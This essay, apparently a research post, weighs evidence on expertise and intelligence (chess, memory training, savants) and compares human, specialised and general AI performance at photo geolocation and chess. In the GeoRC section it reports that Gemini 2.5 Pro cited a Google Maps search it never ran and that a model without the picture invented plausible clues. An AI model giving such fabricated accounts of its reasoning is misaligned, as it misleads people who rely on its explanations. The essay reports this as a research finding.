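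He also developed what Chase and Ericsson call a retrieval structure, a system for recalling the coded groups in the right order. At first he remembered almost nothing after an hour's session. By the end of his training he could recall more than 90 per cent of the digits he had heard in a session, which means he was storing them in long-term memory, where the limit of about seven items does not apply. After only six months he matched two famous memory experts at memorising a grid of 50 digits, and after a year and a half he was substantially better than they were.

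None of this helped SF remember letters. When the experimenters gave him random consonants, he remembered about seven, like anyone else. People who do well on memory-span tests also tend to do well on intelligence tests, so an examiner who had tested SF only with digits might have wrongly concluded that he had an extraordinary mind.

SF was only one person, and an average college student is probably above the average for the population. He also knew a great deal about running before he started, so his 250 hours in the laboratory understate his relevant experience. The volunteer who gave up never found a memory system. Chase and Ericsson call that person unmotivated, but thinking to use running times may also have taken some ingenuity. Even so, SF had shown no sign of exceptional ability before he set a record.

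SF is better evidence for the calibration reading than any of Expertium's five people, because he himself wrongly thought the feat impossible one day before he began to improve. But his case also counts against the attribution step, because an observer who saw only the finished performance would have wrongly credited it to a remarkable intellect.

### The measured link with intelligence

In *Expert Performance*, Ericsson and Charness (1994) concluded from such research that expertise depends mainly on acquired skills and changes in the body, which elite performers develop through supervised practice that starts at a very young age and continues at a high daily level for more than a decade. In a 2007 article, Ericsson and two colleagues went further and denied that experts' performance is correlated with their IQ at all, giving chess as one example.

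Burgoyne and colleagues tested the claim about chess with a meta-analysis, which combines the results of earlier studies. They examined 2,287 articles and found 19 studies that measured both chess skill and some mental ability, covering 1,779 people in total. They summarise the link as a correlation, r, which is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 when one rises in perfect step with the other.

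Fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, correlated with chess skill at r = 0.24. The correlations for short-term memory, processing speed and acquired knowledge were almost the same. Squaring r gives the share of the differences in chess skill associated with differences in reasoning, about 6 per cent. The link is therefore weak but real, and Ericsson's claim was too strong. Gobet, who had written with Simon in 1996 that chess skill and general ability are uncorrelated, co-wrote this study.

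For full IQ tests, the correlation was only 0.10, which is too small to distinguish from zero with just six results. One group of elite young players, with a correlation of −0.51, pulled the average down. Without that group, the average rises to 0.24.

Burgoyne and colleagues also sorted the tests by content. Chess skill correlated more strongly with numerical ability (0.35) than with verbal ability (0.19) or spatial ability (0.13). Among players with official ratings, the spatial correlation fell to 0.05. These results give little support to the common belief that a chess champion must be unusually good at picturing things in general.

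### A worked example

We can use the correlation between chess skill and reasoning ability, r, to estimate a player's reasoning ability from their chess skill. Statisticians measure distance from the average in standard deviations. About two thirds of people are within one standard deviation of the average, and only about one in 30,000 is more than four above it. If a player is z standard deviations above average in chess, we should expect them to be r × z standard deviations above average in reasoning.

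If r is 0.24, a player whose skill is four standard deviations above average has an expected IQ advantage of 0.24 × 4 = 0.96 standard deviations. That is about 14 points, since IQ tests usually set one standard deviation at 15. The table repeats the calculation with other correlations.

| Correlation between chess and reasoning | Source of the figure | Expected advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | Adult players | 7 points |
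| 0.24 | All players | 14 points |
| 0.32 | Young players | 19 points |
| 1.00 | Imaginary case in which chess measures reasoning perfectly | 60 points |

The data justify a much smaller inference about Carlsen's intelligence from his chess than the last row would, and a very uncertain one. Treating his chess as a direct measure of his intelligence assumes something close to that row. With r at 0.24, players of equal chess skill differ in reasoning almost as much as players in general do. About one in six players at this extreme level would reason no better than the average player.

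"Average" here means the average of the people in the studies, most of whom already played chess. In the five studies that reported full IQ scores, the mean was 120.5, so someone 14 points above the typical player could have an IQ of about 135. The high mean does not show that chess raises IQ or that playing well requires a high one, because intelligent people may be more attracted to the game.

The calculation also depends on the relationship being the same at every skill level. In samples with an average rating of 2,000 or more, the correlation was −0.10, which is indistinguishable from zero. On that evidence, we can't infer which of two experts reasons better from which one plays better.

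### Why expert samples can mislead

Ability can be important even if it has almost no correlation with performance among experts. Burgoyne illustrated this with a basketball comparison, reported by Medical Xpress (2016). Height has essentially no correlation with points scored among the world's best players, but a tall person still has a better chance than a short one of joining them. Nearly everyone at that level is tall, so the remaining differences in height explain little of the difference in scoring.

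Statisticians call this restriction of range, and they can partly correct for it. Suppose k is the spread of skill in the wider population divided by the spread in the sample. If the relationship is a straight line and the sample was selected only by skill, the formula is:

corrected r = r × k ÷ √(1 − r² + r² × k²)

Burgoyne and colleagues found a correlation of 0.14 between chess skill and reasoning among players with official ratings. The ratings in their samples had an average standard deviation of 148 points, compared with 200 for the Elo system as a whole. The ratio of the two, k, is about 1.35, and correcting for the narrower spread raises the correlation to 0.19. Including casual players and beginners would widen the spread further, and with a hypothetical standard deviation of 400, the corrected correlation would be about 0.36.

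Selection can even make a helpful ability look harmful. If a club admits only people whose ability and practice add up to 100, a member with 70 units of ability needs 30 of practice, and a member with 40 needs 60. Members with more ability will have practised less, even though ability and practice both helped them get in. Similar selection could explain the correlation of −0.51 among the elite young players, though the correlation alone cannot show that it does.

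With these corrections, the link between intelligence and chess is stronger than it looks among experts, but still not strong. Even a correlation of 0.36 would give our player an expected advantage of about 22 points, far short of 60.

### The evidence for general ability

People who give intelligence a larger role can start from the g factor, the shared element in people's scores on different mental tests. It corresponds almost exactly to a full IQ score, which Burgoyne and colleagues describe as the best single predictor of performance at work and in education. The g factor shows that human abilities are not randomly distributed, which is part of what the argument from extreme skill requires. It does not prove that the brain has one general capacity, because a correlation can arise without a single underlying cause.

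Ericsson replies that experts gradually develop skills that let them do without general ability. SF, for example, used running times to get around an ordinary limit on memory. But if this happened everywhere, intelligence tests should predict job performance less well as people gain experience, and several large studies found no such decline. Burgoyne and colleagues suggest that whether experts can do without general ability may depend on the task. A chess player may be able to rely on stored patterns, while a musician who is sight-reading has to respond to new material at a fixed speed.

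This difference affects what we can infer from Expertium's examples. In a field where the same patterns recur, enough practice can make up for a lot of the difference in general ability. Inventors keep facing new problems, so general ability may matter more for them. That would fit the long-term study of gifted young people that Sotala cites, in which patents were more common at the top of the most able 1 per cent than at the bottom. If so, inventors would be better examples of what intelligence can do than chess champions.

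General ability may also affect how quickly people learn. If it does, it should matter most at the start, before differences in practice build up. The chess results fit this pattern. The correlation between chess skill and reasoning was 0.32 among young players and 0.11 among adults. In one study of 21 children who were just learning the game, chess skill and intelligence test scores had a correlation of 0.47. But all the adults had official ratings and most of the young players did not, and the skill of unrated players was nearly always measured with a chess test instead of tournament results. Burgoyne and colleagues therefore could not separate the effects of age, skill and type of test. None of these figures directly measures speed of learning, which would require following people through the same number of hours of practice.

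Practice does not explain everything either. Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald found in 2014 that deliberate practice, effortful training designed to improve performance, accounts for a sizeable share of the differences in performance, but less than half. Intelligence may not explain all of the rest, since starting age could also matter. In a study by Gobet and Guillermo Campitelli, about 24 per cent of chess players who had started by the age of 12 reached international level, compared with 2 per cent of those who started later. Early starters also had higher ratings after the researchers adjusted for the amount of training. Coaching, motivation, money and luck could also contribute.

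The attribution step therefore holds only in a weak form. Intelligence helps people acquire extreme skills, probably more in some fields than in others, but a skill like Carlsen's is mostly evidence of other things. A far more intelligent machine could still gain a lot from its intelligence. The correlation of 0.24 comes from people who differ moderately in ability and enormously in training, so we can't use it to predict what would happen if ability increased far beyond the human range.

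### Savants

A savant has an outstanding skill in one area alongside a developmental condition or a serious limitation in general ability. For example, a savant may need help with everyday life but be able to name the weekday for almost any date. If the attribution step meant that an extreme skill always requires high general intelligence, one such person would refute it, at least for that skill.

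The skills in which savants appear probably depend only loosely on general ability. Suppose a skill has a correlation of 0.24 with reasoning, and both follow the usual bell curve. Among people four standard deviations above average in the skill, roughly one in 900 would be at least two standard deviations below average in reasoning, which corresponds to an IQ of 70 or less. We should therefore expect some such people to exist. If the correlation were 0.8, there would be practically none.

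This conclusion does not extend to every skill. Calendar calculation has fixed rules and a narrow subject, so a person can become very good at it without understanding much else. Running a large organisation requires many different skills at once, so a savant at it would be much more surprising. Expertium's list contains feats of both kinds, which is a good reason to examine them separately.

### Four feats and their explanations

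Rainbolt, one of the five people Expertium discusses, has his own section. For the other four, the ratings use "intelligence" to mean the kind of general reasoning ability that mental tests measure. Expertium uses the word more broadly to include persuasion, so intelligence would explain Voss's success by definition.

Research on chess memory suggests that Magnus Carlsen's ability to play without seeing the board is largely the same talent as his ability to play well. In experiments by the Finnish psychologist Pertti Saariluoma, strong players remembered positions better than weaker ones, even when someone read out the pieces one at a time. Masters were also better than novices at saying whether a named square is light or dark. A player who knows the board this well needs the physical one much less. ChristianKl, who made this point in a comment to Expertium, added that some people who try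 blindfold chess are surprised at how easy it is.

Playing ten games at once is harder because the player has to keep them apart. But each position divides into familiar patterns, so he does not have to hold 320 separate pieces in mind. SF showed that, with practice, a person can store large amounts of such material in long-term memory as it arrives.

Carlsen's ability to memorise a famous position in two seconds is also less strange than it sounds. De Groot's best players could put 23 or 24 of 25 pieces back in place after looking at a position for five seconds or less. Expertium notes that Carlsen's position came from a well-known game, but limited evidence from Chase and Simon suggests that recognising the game helps very little. Their master recognised four of nine test positions within a second, and he recalled 83 per cent of the pieces in those and 79 per cent in the others.

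Intelligence probably explains only a small part of Carlsen's skill. His blindfold play adds almost no evidence for the role of intelligence, since we would expect it from someone who plays chess as well as he does.

**Stephen Wiltshire** is autistic, and people often describe him as a savant. Expertium's most impressive claim about him is that he drew every building in New York with the right number of floors and windows. To confirm it, someone would have to compare the whole nineteen-foot drawing with photographs taken from the same route, and decide how to treat windows he could not have seen. An impressive likeness is much easier to verify than a perfect count, and admirers may easily exaggerate the first into the second.

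Chunking suggests how a person could get many windows right without remembering each of them. If a tower has 40 identical floors with 12 windows on each, those two numbers and the pattern are enough to draw all 480. Researchers could test this with a version of Chase and Simon's random board, showing Wiltshire an invented city whose windows followed no pattern and measuring how much of his accuracy remained. If he kept most of it, he would have an exceptional memory for visual detail in general, but if he lost most of it, his accuracy would depend largely on his knowledge of buildings.

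Neither result would make general intelligence the main explanation. Bunthut, another commenter, argued that Wiltshire adds only perfect memory to normal human skill. That understates his drawing skill, which takes years of training in line and perspective. But memory and drawing skill together could produce the picture, so intelligence probably explains little of it.

Expertium says that Joaquín Guzmán ran a drug empire while in prison. Lukas Finnveden replied by quoting an account in which Guzmán's brother, Arturo Guzmán Loera, ran it. Associates brought Guzmán suitcases of cash to bribe prison workers, and the guards behaved like his servants. According to the same account, Mexico and the United States still considered him a major trafficker. This is consistent with him giving some orders, but it does not show that he managed the business.

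If this account is right, Guzmán's feat was to keep the loyalty of his organisation and live in luxury behind bars, which is different from the feat Expertium describes. Finnveden still finds the loyalty impressive. It could have come from good judgement in choosing people, but family ties, money and fear would also produce it. Another commenter, Mars_Will_Be_Ours, set the case aside because Mexican prisons were so easy to penetrate.

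Building a cartel may well have taken considerable intelligence, but Guzmán did that before the events in Expertium's example, when he was free and could meet, pay and threaten people. Intelligence probably explains little of what he did from inside the prison, and the most remarkable part of the story may not have happened as Expertium tells it.

Chris Voss's case depends on what the bank robbers stood to gain by holding out. Finnveden suggests that surrender is often the sensible choice. His impression is that American police do not let surrounded hostage takers trade their hostages for an escape, and violence risks death or a longer sentence. The robbers might still have had reason to bargain for a shorter sentence first.

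Frightened robbers with guns may not see that holding out is pointless, so a negotiator still has to keep them calm long enough to recognise where their interests lie. This takes skill, but it is easier than persuading someone to act against their own interests.

The result of one siege cannot show how much Voss contributed. If nine out of ten surrounded robbers surrender no matter who negotiates, even a perfect negotiator would change the outcome of only one siege in ten. To measure Voss's skill, we would have to compare his record with those of other negotiators in similar sieges, including the ones that ended badly. His experience alone doesn't establish his skill because, as Sotala notes, in some professions where the work gives poor feedback, experienced people do little better than novices.

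Intelligence may explain some of Voss's success, since he had to understand what two strangers wanted and choose his words accordingly. But training, temperament and the police outside the bank could also explain much of it. The role of intelligence is harder to judge here than in the other three cases.

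## Locating photographs: an expert, a specialised machine and general models

Rainbolt's speciality is working out where a photograph was taken. Researchers have scored expert players, a machine built for the task and general AI models on this in similar ways, so we can compare how each acquired the skill.

Most of the evidence comes from GeoGuessr, a game that the Swedish developer Anton Wallén released in 2013. Players see a place in Google Street View and mark where they think it is on a map. In some matches at the game's World Cup, they can move along the road, according to PC Gamer's *'This time I'm actually cooked'*. In others they must stay where they are, and in the strictest they also can't turn or zoom.

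A guess earns up to 5,000 points. GeoGuessr doesn't publish its scoring rule, but Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GeoGuesser Bench*, use a formula that players and earlier researchers worked out:

score = 5000 × exp(−10d ÷ 14,917)

Here d is the error in kilometres, and 14,917 km is the diagonal of the rectangle that contains the world map. An error of 100 km earns 4,676 points and an error of 1,000 km earns 2,558. Avoiding large errors therefore matters much more to the score than being precise. A player who is 20 km out beats one who is 50 km out by only about 98 points, while a guess 500 km out scores more than 1,400 points below a perfect one.

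### How experts play

The software developer Willison (2025) quotes Sam Patterson, a competitive player who has a flashcard deck with hundreds of entries on road lines, power poles, bollards (short roadside posts), architecture and number plates. Patterson has also studied Google's cameras. Street View pictures come from several generations of equipment, and those of any one country tend to come from only one or two generations. In Nigeria and Tunisia, a second car follows the camera car. In Senegal, Montenegro and Albania, the software that joins the pictures left large rifts in the sky.

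Because of those rifts, a Street View picture of "nothing but sky" can contain a clue unrelated to the weather. But the rifts don't explain how Rainbolt placed a blue sky in Indonesia.

Other experts rely on similar details. *GeoRC* (Talreja, Diao and colleagues, 2026) collected written explanations from three top players for 500 Street View scenes. One of them, the 2025 world champion Radu Casapu, had prepared for the tournament by exploring Street View and noting what he saw in a journal. The players mentioned roadside infrastructure most often, followed by vegetation and architecture. One recognised Panama by the yellow and black stripes at the end of a bridge. Another ruled out Sweden because the dashes along the edge of the road were long, as they are in Norway. In a scene from Argentina, an expert compared the angles of a ridge and a road with the map and suggested a particular provincial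 route.

A beginner could learn any one of these facts in a minute, but the experts have learned many and can quickly spot the useful one, much as chess masters recognise familiar groups of pieces.

Rainbolt's skill with roads fits this description, but his guesses from pictures of the sky are harder to judge. Astral Codex Ten describes a video of such guesses but does not establish how selective it is. In one clip, Rainbolt says he was basically lucky and that the guess will look like cheating to anyone who sees it out of context. In another, he says he could "never explain" how he did it. One reader proposed a better test, in which 100 random people would each send Rainbolt a photograph of blue sky.

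### A machine built for the game

PIGEON, which began as a class project at Stanford, does nothing except locate photographs. Haas, Skreta and colleagues (2023), in *PIGEON*, describe how they made it:

1. They started with CLIP, an OpenAI model that had learned to match 400 million images with their captions.
2. They collected 100,000 random GeoGuessr locations and saved four pictures from each, facing in four directions.
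3. They generated captions from what they knew about each place, such as its region, its climate and the side of the road people drive on. They then trained CLIP further on the pictures and captions.
4. They divided the world into 2,203 cells, following political borders where they could, and trained a final layer to pick the right cell.
5. To choose a spot, PIGEON compares the new picture with the training pictures from its five likeliest cells.

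The fourth step includes partial credit for near misses, because otherwise the training would treat a guess in the next cell as no better than one on another continent. The target value for a cell is exp(−x ÷ 75), where x is how many kilometres further its centre is from the true location than the correct cell's centre is. The target is therefore 1 for the correct cell, 0.37 for a cell 75 km further away and about 0.02 for one 300 km further away.

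PIGEON named the right country for 92 per cent of the 5,000 locations that Haas and colleagues had kept out of its training. Half its guesses were within about 44 km of the true location, and 5 per cent were within 1 km.

PIGEON then played 458 matches against people who didn't know their opponent was a machine. Its guesses were closer than those of players in the Champion Division, the top 0.01 per cent. It also had less information, because it used four still pictures from one spot, while its opponents could explore the street. Fewer than 2 per cent of the locations were within 100 metres of one it had trained on.

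PIGEON won all six of its games against a leading professional. The paper doesn't name him, but Windows Central's *New AI pinpoints your exact location from one photo* identifies him as Rainbolt. He had already lost to PIGEON, which could do little except locate photographs, when Expertium used him to suggest what a general intelligence might do.

PIGEON can't discuss its guess or use what it has learned about Panama to answer a question about the country. It is also less reliable away from ordinary streets. The pictures it was most uncertain about included tunnels, open water, forests, dark places and building interiors. *AI Is Scarily Good at Guessing the Location of Random Photos* (Schneier, 2023) reports a trial with personal photographs. The program placed a San Francisco street within a few blocks and a Yellowstone campsite within about 35 miles, but it placed an Idaho canyon in New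 Zealand.

The same team trained a related model, PIGEOTTO, on about 4.5 million photographs from Flickr and Wikipedia. It did better on holiday pictures, and it placed one showing a person drinking from a red cup within 13 km of where it was taken. It could not locate a picture of a water bottle or another of a buoy at sea.

However, much of what PIGEON needed was already in the original CLIP, a model that had learned from captioned images of all kinds. Haas and colleagues tested a stripped-down version of PIGEON that added just one new layer to CLIP. It saw one picture instead of four and got no partial credit in training, but it still named the right country 72 per cent of the time.

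Haas and colleagues didn't release the full trained model because of the risk of misuse. Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union fears that such tools could help stalkers and let governments check where people have travelled (Brumfiel, 2023).

### The o3 tests of 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released o3, a general model that works through a problem at length before it answers. The journalist Kelsey Piper gave it a photograph of a beach, and it correctly identified Marina State Beach in Monterey, California. Some people suspected it had read location data hidden in the file or remembered where she lived.

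Scott Alexander tested this with pictures of his own, using a long set of instructions that Piper had written. The first picture came from Street View, and the others were old personal photographs that he had never put online. He removed the hidden data by taking screenshots, and he mirrored the images to make them harder to match with Street View. Astral Codex Ten gives the results:

| Picture | True location | o3's answer |
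|---|---|---|
| A flat, empty plain | Texas–New Mexico border | The right region, but about 110 miles off when asked for a point |
| Rocks and the flag of an imaginary country | Near Gorak Shep, Nepal | Just north-east of Gorak Shep, within 8 km |
| A student's room | Sonoma State University, California | Ohio State University, offered as a typical example |
| A close-up of a lawn | Westland, Michigan | The Pacific Northwest |
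| A close-up of brown water | The Mekong in northern Thailand | The Ganges, with the Mekong in fourth place |
| The house with that lawn | Westland, Michigan | A suburb of Minneapolis |

The model did better with an empty plain than with a house on a suburban street, which surprised Alexander. When he told it that the river picture was from 2008, it moved the Mekong to first place but chose a stretch near Phnom Penh, far downstream of the correct spot.

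His readers had mixed results too. When one of them tried ten pictures, o3 placed four within about 3 km of the right spot but missed by more than 700 km on another four, including a scene in Illinois that it placed in Japan. The reader noticed that o3 did best with tourist destinations. Alexander thought this was the most useful rule he had seen, since it explained the results for the beach, the Nepalese trail and his unremarkable old house. It also fits the experience of another reader, whose pictures of mountains in Kyrgyzstan o3 placed in Colorado. People have probably posted far more pictures of Colorado.

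The picture of the flag suggests that o3 may also use knowledge about human behaviour. One commenter argued that anyone who plants a fantasy flag among Himalayan rocks is likely to be near Everest. Alexander doubted that o3 had made this inference, because its reasoning concerned the trail and not Everest Base Camp. If it did, that would be better evidence of general ability than recognising the rocks, since o3 would have applied what it knows about people to a question of geography.

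Patterson played o3 over five rounds. Willison's *o3 Beats a Master-Level Geoguessr Player* reports that Patterson's rating put him just below the Champion Division. He made the better guess in three rounds but lost on points because o3 was much closer in the other two. HackSignal's *AI Triumphs Over GeoGuessr Master in Landmark Visual Analysis Challenge* gives the totals as 23,179 for o3 and 22,054 for Patterson. Patterson also put false coordinates in the image files, and o3 rejected them because they didn't match the scenery. According to his summary, quoted in Hasnain's *o3 Beats a Master-Level Geoguessr Player* (2025), Patterson was faster, usually needing less than two minutes while o3 often took more than four.

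Alexander didn't accept that this put o3 only at the top of the human range. Patterson hadn't used Piper's instructions, which she said improved the model considerably. Alexander also found Patterson's pictures too easy, since about half contained signs with place names. If every contestant can find the right town, the winner may just be whoever clicks closest to the right spot in it. But a harder test would also need human contestants, and Alexander's own test of six pictures had none. He doubted that any person could identify the beach or the rocks, but he hadn't tested this.

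It isn't clear how much of o3's skill came from broad training. Daniel Kang, another of Alexander's commenters, thought OpenAI had probably trained it on many tasks like GeoGuessr, because the answers are easy to check. In that case o3 would partly resemble PIGEON, since it would have had special practice on top of its general training. Alexander granted that o3's skill might not be an example of general intelligence. He also pointed out that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which he thought less likely to have had such practice, did almost as well on one set of locations.

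### Measurements from 2026

The three experts who wrote explanations for Talreja and colleagues are very strong players, and two of them were also slightly better than the AI models at naming countries. Casapu was right 97.33 per cent of the time and the second expert 96.67 per cent. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 91.2 per cent, just above the third expert's 90 per cent.

These figures probably come from different sets of scenes. The experts' percentages match whole numbers of correct answers out of the 150 scenes that all three described, and the models' match whole numbers out of all 500. The experts also sometimes used a compass, which the models didn't have.

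Experts and models differed more in the evidence they gave. Talreja and colleagues had a language model score, out of 100, how well the points in each explanation matched an expert's. The experts scored about 57 against one another, since two people can recognise a country from different details. The best AI model, GPT-4.1, scored about 44. A language model given the location but not the picture scored 18 by inventing plausible evidence, and some small models given the picture scored only slightly higher.

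An explanation can score low and still be true, because it might include a real clue that the expert left out. But Talreja and colleagues also found clear errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro misidentified a Czech roadside post as German and chose the wrong country. It correctly placed another scene in Ukraine, but its explanation cited a Google Maps search as confirmation, although the model had no search tool.

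Mao and colleagues tested 23 models in a copy of Street View where the models could turn, zoom and move. For a human comparison they used 42 rounds from the World Cup finals of 2023 and 2024. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, averaged 4,352.4 points. The better of the two finalists' guesses in each round averaged 4,770.3. We can turn these averages back into distances by solving the scoring formula for d:

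d = −1,491.7 × ln(average score ÷ 5000)

- Claude Opus 4.8: −1,491.7 × ln(0.8705) ≈ 207 km
- Better finalist: −1,491.7 × ln(0.9541) ≈ 70 km

Each result is the error at which a single guess would earn the average score. The average error could be much larger, because a few very bad guesses could raise it substantially.

The comparison favours the humans in some ways and the models in others. Taking the better of two guesses makes the human score higher than one finalist would usually achieve. The finalists could also mark their guesses on a map, while the models had to state coordinates from memory. But the finalists had one minute per round, and the models had up to 40 steps to look around. The matches were also public, so the models could have seen them in training, but most models did even better on 80 locations that did not come from a tournament.

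Models also scored zero when they gave no answer, which lowered many of the averages. Claude Opus 4.8 ran out of steps in two rounds and averaged 4,570 points over the other 40, equivalent to an error of about 134 km. When Mao and colleagues stopped it from moving, it averaged 4,646 points over all 42 rounds, or about 110 km. Most models seem to have lost more by using up steps on movement than they gained from the extra clues. Claude Fable 5 averaged 4,937 points on the rounds it answered, which is above the finalists' average, but it scored zero on 18 of the 42. Those 18 may have been the hardest, so the higher average doesn't show that it outperformed the finalists.

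The 23 models don't include GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 Argon, which were all announced or released by the end of September 2026, so the 418-point gap applies to slightly older models. The gap is too small, and the conditions are too uneven, to support a claim that human experts have a lasting advantage.

Mao and colleagues also asked the models to find things that were out of sight at the start. A model might have to walk to a shop and read its name, or count the objects along a route. The best score was 35 per cent. Models that were good at working out where they were tended to be only slightly better at this, with a correlation of 0.39 between the two rankings. GPT-5.4 came third in one of the location tests but tied for eighteenth at finding objects.

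With 23 models, the true correlation could plausibly be from about zero to 0.69. Some of the weakness also came from models running out of steps. Even so, a model that can recognise a country from its road lines may be poor at walking down one of its streets to read a sign, which we wouldn't expect of a person.

### Different training, similar results

Casapu named the right country about 97 per cent of the time, PIGEON 92 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Pro 91 per cent. They were tested on different sets of scenes, so we can't use these figures to rank them, but all three are clearly very good at the task. Casapu learned by studying and playing, PIGEON learned from labelled street scenes, and Gemini is a general model.

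This is a problem for the attribution step, because if we see only a series of correct guesses, we can't tell which kind of training produced them, let alone how intelligent the guesser is in other respects. PIGEON, like the chess engine, is a counterexample.

General intelligence may still affect how quickly someone learns the skill, but it is hard to say whether people need fewer examples than PIGEON did. Haas and colleagues believe that a top player sees more locations over a career than the 100,000 in PIGEON's training set, but they give no count. PIGEON also benefited from the 400 million images used to train CLIP, while a human player has years of everyday experience to draw on.

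Specialised and general training are also hard to separate in these cases. PIGEON depended on a general model, o3 may have had special practice, and human players combine flashcards with what they already know about languages and climates.

### When the trick has an explanation

Alexander's first reaction to o3 was that he finally knew how the chimpanzee felt when it saw the helicopter. By the end of his tests he was a little calmer. The model seemed to use cues people can understand, such as vegetation, rock and the colour of the sky and water, and it failed when a picture had almost no information.

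He then wondered whether his calm was justified. Perhaps this was a saner view, or perhaps everything feels ordinary once it has happened. He worried that he would end up dismissing any achievement as "simple pattern-matching", even one that would have seemed unbelievable a few weeks earlier.

He has good reason to worry, because an explanation given after the result is easy to accept. Few people who hear that o3 recognised a beach by its sand would have predicted that sand was enough. The explanation may also be false. Talreja and colleagues' experiment with the unseen pictures shows that a language model can write a plausible list of clues for a place without seeing a picture of it, so o3's mention of sand and surf is weak evidence of how it found the beach. Haas and colleagues had somewhat better evidence for PIGEON, because they could examine which parts of an image affected it. In their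 published examples, these parts included plants, road markings, utility posts and signs, which human experts also look at.

We can separate understanding from hindsight by checking whether an explanation predicts anything. "It's only pattern-matching" would have fitted a correct answer for the suburban house just as well as the wrong one. The rule about tourist destinations is more useful because it predicts that o3 will do worse in places that few people photograph. When Alexander tried two more mountains, o3 identified Mount Fuji but missed Mount Olympus on its first guess. He took this as support for the rule, since Fuji gets more tourists, but two mountains are a very small test.

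Alexander could also have been less surprised if he had known about earlier systems. PIGEON had beaten a famous professional two years before Alexander tested o3, and PIGEOTTO had already located ordinary photographs from places it had never seen. Someone who knew about both would still not have predicted that o3 would locate the rocks in Nepal, but would have had much less reason to think that a machine couldn't do this sort of thing. Alexander's sense of magic came partly from what o3 could do and partly from not having followed the subject, which fits the calibration reading's account of such surprises.

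## Whether one AI system gathers many superhuman skills

Locating photographs is one skill, but the accumulation step requires a system that has many at once, like Viliam's superhero. Machines have had individual superhuman skills for decades, so the question here is whether one system combines many of them, and if so, why.

### One learning method, three separate players

People wrote a great deal of chess knowledge into traditional chess engines. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that starts with only the rules of a game. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result. The program plays against itself, using a search procedure that draws on both outputs to choose moves. Training then adjusts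 the network to bring its estimates closer to the actual results and its probabilities closer to the moves the search ranked highly. A better network improves the search, which produces better games to learn from.

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a leading chess engine, after four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips. In 100-game matches, the fully trained program won 28 games and drew 72 against Stockfish. It won 90 and lost eight against Elmo, a champion program for shogi (Japanese chess), and won 60 and lost 40 against an earlier DeepMind Go program.

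Silver and colleagues used the same algorithm, network design and almost all the same settings for the three games, but they trained a separate copy for each. Each trained player was therefore as narrow as Deep Blue. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well, and that people still designed the first and last layers of each network by hand.

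DeepMind had therefore acquired three superhuman skills in quick succession without producing any system that had two of them. This fits Drexler's picture of many specialised services better than it fits Viliam's superhero. The method also depends on conditions that most skills lack. A game has exact rules and a clear winner, and a computer can play it millions of times without harming anyone, but no comparable simulator exists for a skill like calming bank robbers.

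### General models at the chessboard

By contrast, developers train language models on broad data, and chess is one of thousands of tasks the models perform. In *LLM CHESS*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) had 44 language models each play 30 games against an opponent that chose legal moves at random. Models trained to reason at length before answering won 45.4 per cent of their games on average, compared with 0.7 per cent for the other models. Many failed before chess skill mattered, because they named illegal moves or didn't follow the instructions. OpenAI's o3, on its low reasoning setting, then played a chess engine with adjustable strength and earned a rating of about 758 on Chess.com's scale, slightly above the average player there.

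*ChessArena* (2026) reports a similar result from over 800 games between 13 language models. None could beat Maia-1100, a program that plays like a human amateur.

Newer models are much stronger. ChessBenchLLM, a small ratings project, tests them against engines of known strength. In its November 2026 table, the best general model, a version of Google's Gemini 4, is rated 2243 on the scale used by the website Lichess. The project converts this to an official rating of roughly 2130, the level of a strong club player. The estimate is based on 13 games, and the true rating could plausibly be 200 points higher or lower.

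Dedicated chess engines are still far ahead. According to a headline on Chessdom, Stockfish has passed a rating of 3700. Ratings from different pools of players aren't directly comparable, but even a rating gap of 1,000 means the weaker side can expect to score about 0.3 per cent of the available game points.

The progress has also been uneven. If chess skill simply followed general ability, each new model in a company's main line should play at least as well as the last one. ChessBenchLLM gives these ratings for OpenAI models on their "high" reasoning setting:

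| Model | Released | Rating | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 1430 | 1277 to 1582 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 1072 | 882 to 1261 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 1148 | 956 to 1339 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 378 | 258 to 498 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 1587 | 1416 to 1758 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 1996 | 1895 to 2096 |

The project gives a program that moves at random a rating of 400, so GPT-5.5 did no better than chance, although GPT-5.1 had played reasonably well five months earlier. A 2023 version of GPT-3.5 is rated 1643, above every model in the table except Astra. The test's rules may partly explain the low ratings, because a model forfeits the game if it twice names an illegal move on the same turn. But failing to keep track of the legal moves is also a real weakness at chess.

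How well a language model plays chess seems to depend heavily on whether someone trained it to play. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) describes a model of this general type, trained specifically on chess, with an estimated rating of 2630. That would put it above about 90 per cent of human grandmasters.

A general model that can operate a computer could also get superhuman skills from existing programs. For example, it could download Stockfish and copy its moves, and the combined system would then play superhuman chess. For the accumulation step, it matters little whether a skill is in the network or in a program the network can run, as long as a suitable program exists. Stockfish exists because people spent decades building chess engines, but most of the skills that would bring power have no equivalent program.

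### Do skills rise together?

One game can't show whether AI skills in general tend to go together. Researchers have studied this using benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models, and the methods psychologists developed to study the g factor in people.

Researchers start with a table that has one row for each model and one column for each benchmark, and calculate the correlation between every pair of columns. Then they find the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. Factor analysis, a related method, is meant to separate the variation that benchmarks share from the variation specific to each one.

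In the simple case where all pairs of benchmarks have the same correlation r, and there are K benchmarks, the share of the variation that the first component captures is:

share = (1 + (K − 1) × r) ÷ K

If 12 benchmarks are uncorrelated (r = 0), the first component explains one twelfth of the variance, or 8 per cent. It explains 36 per cent when r is 0.3 and 81 per cent when r is 0.79. A dominant first component is therefore mostly another way of expressing high correlations, which mean that a model that beats another on one test usually beats it on the rest.

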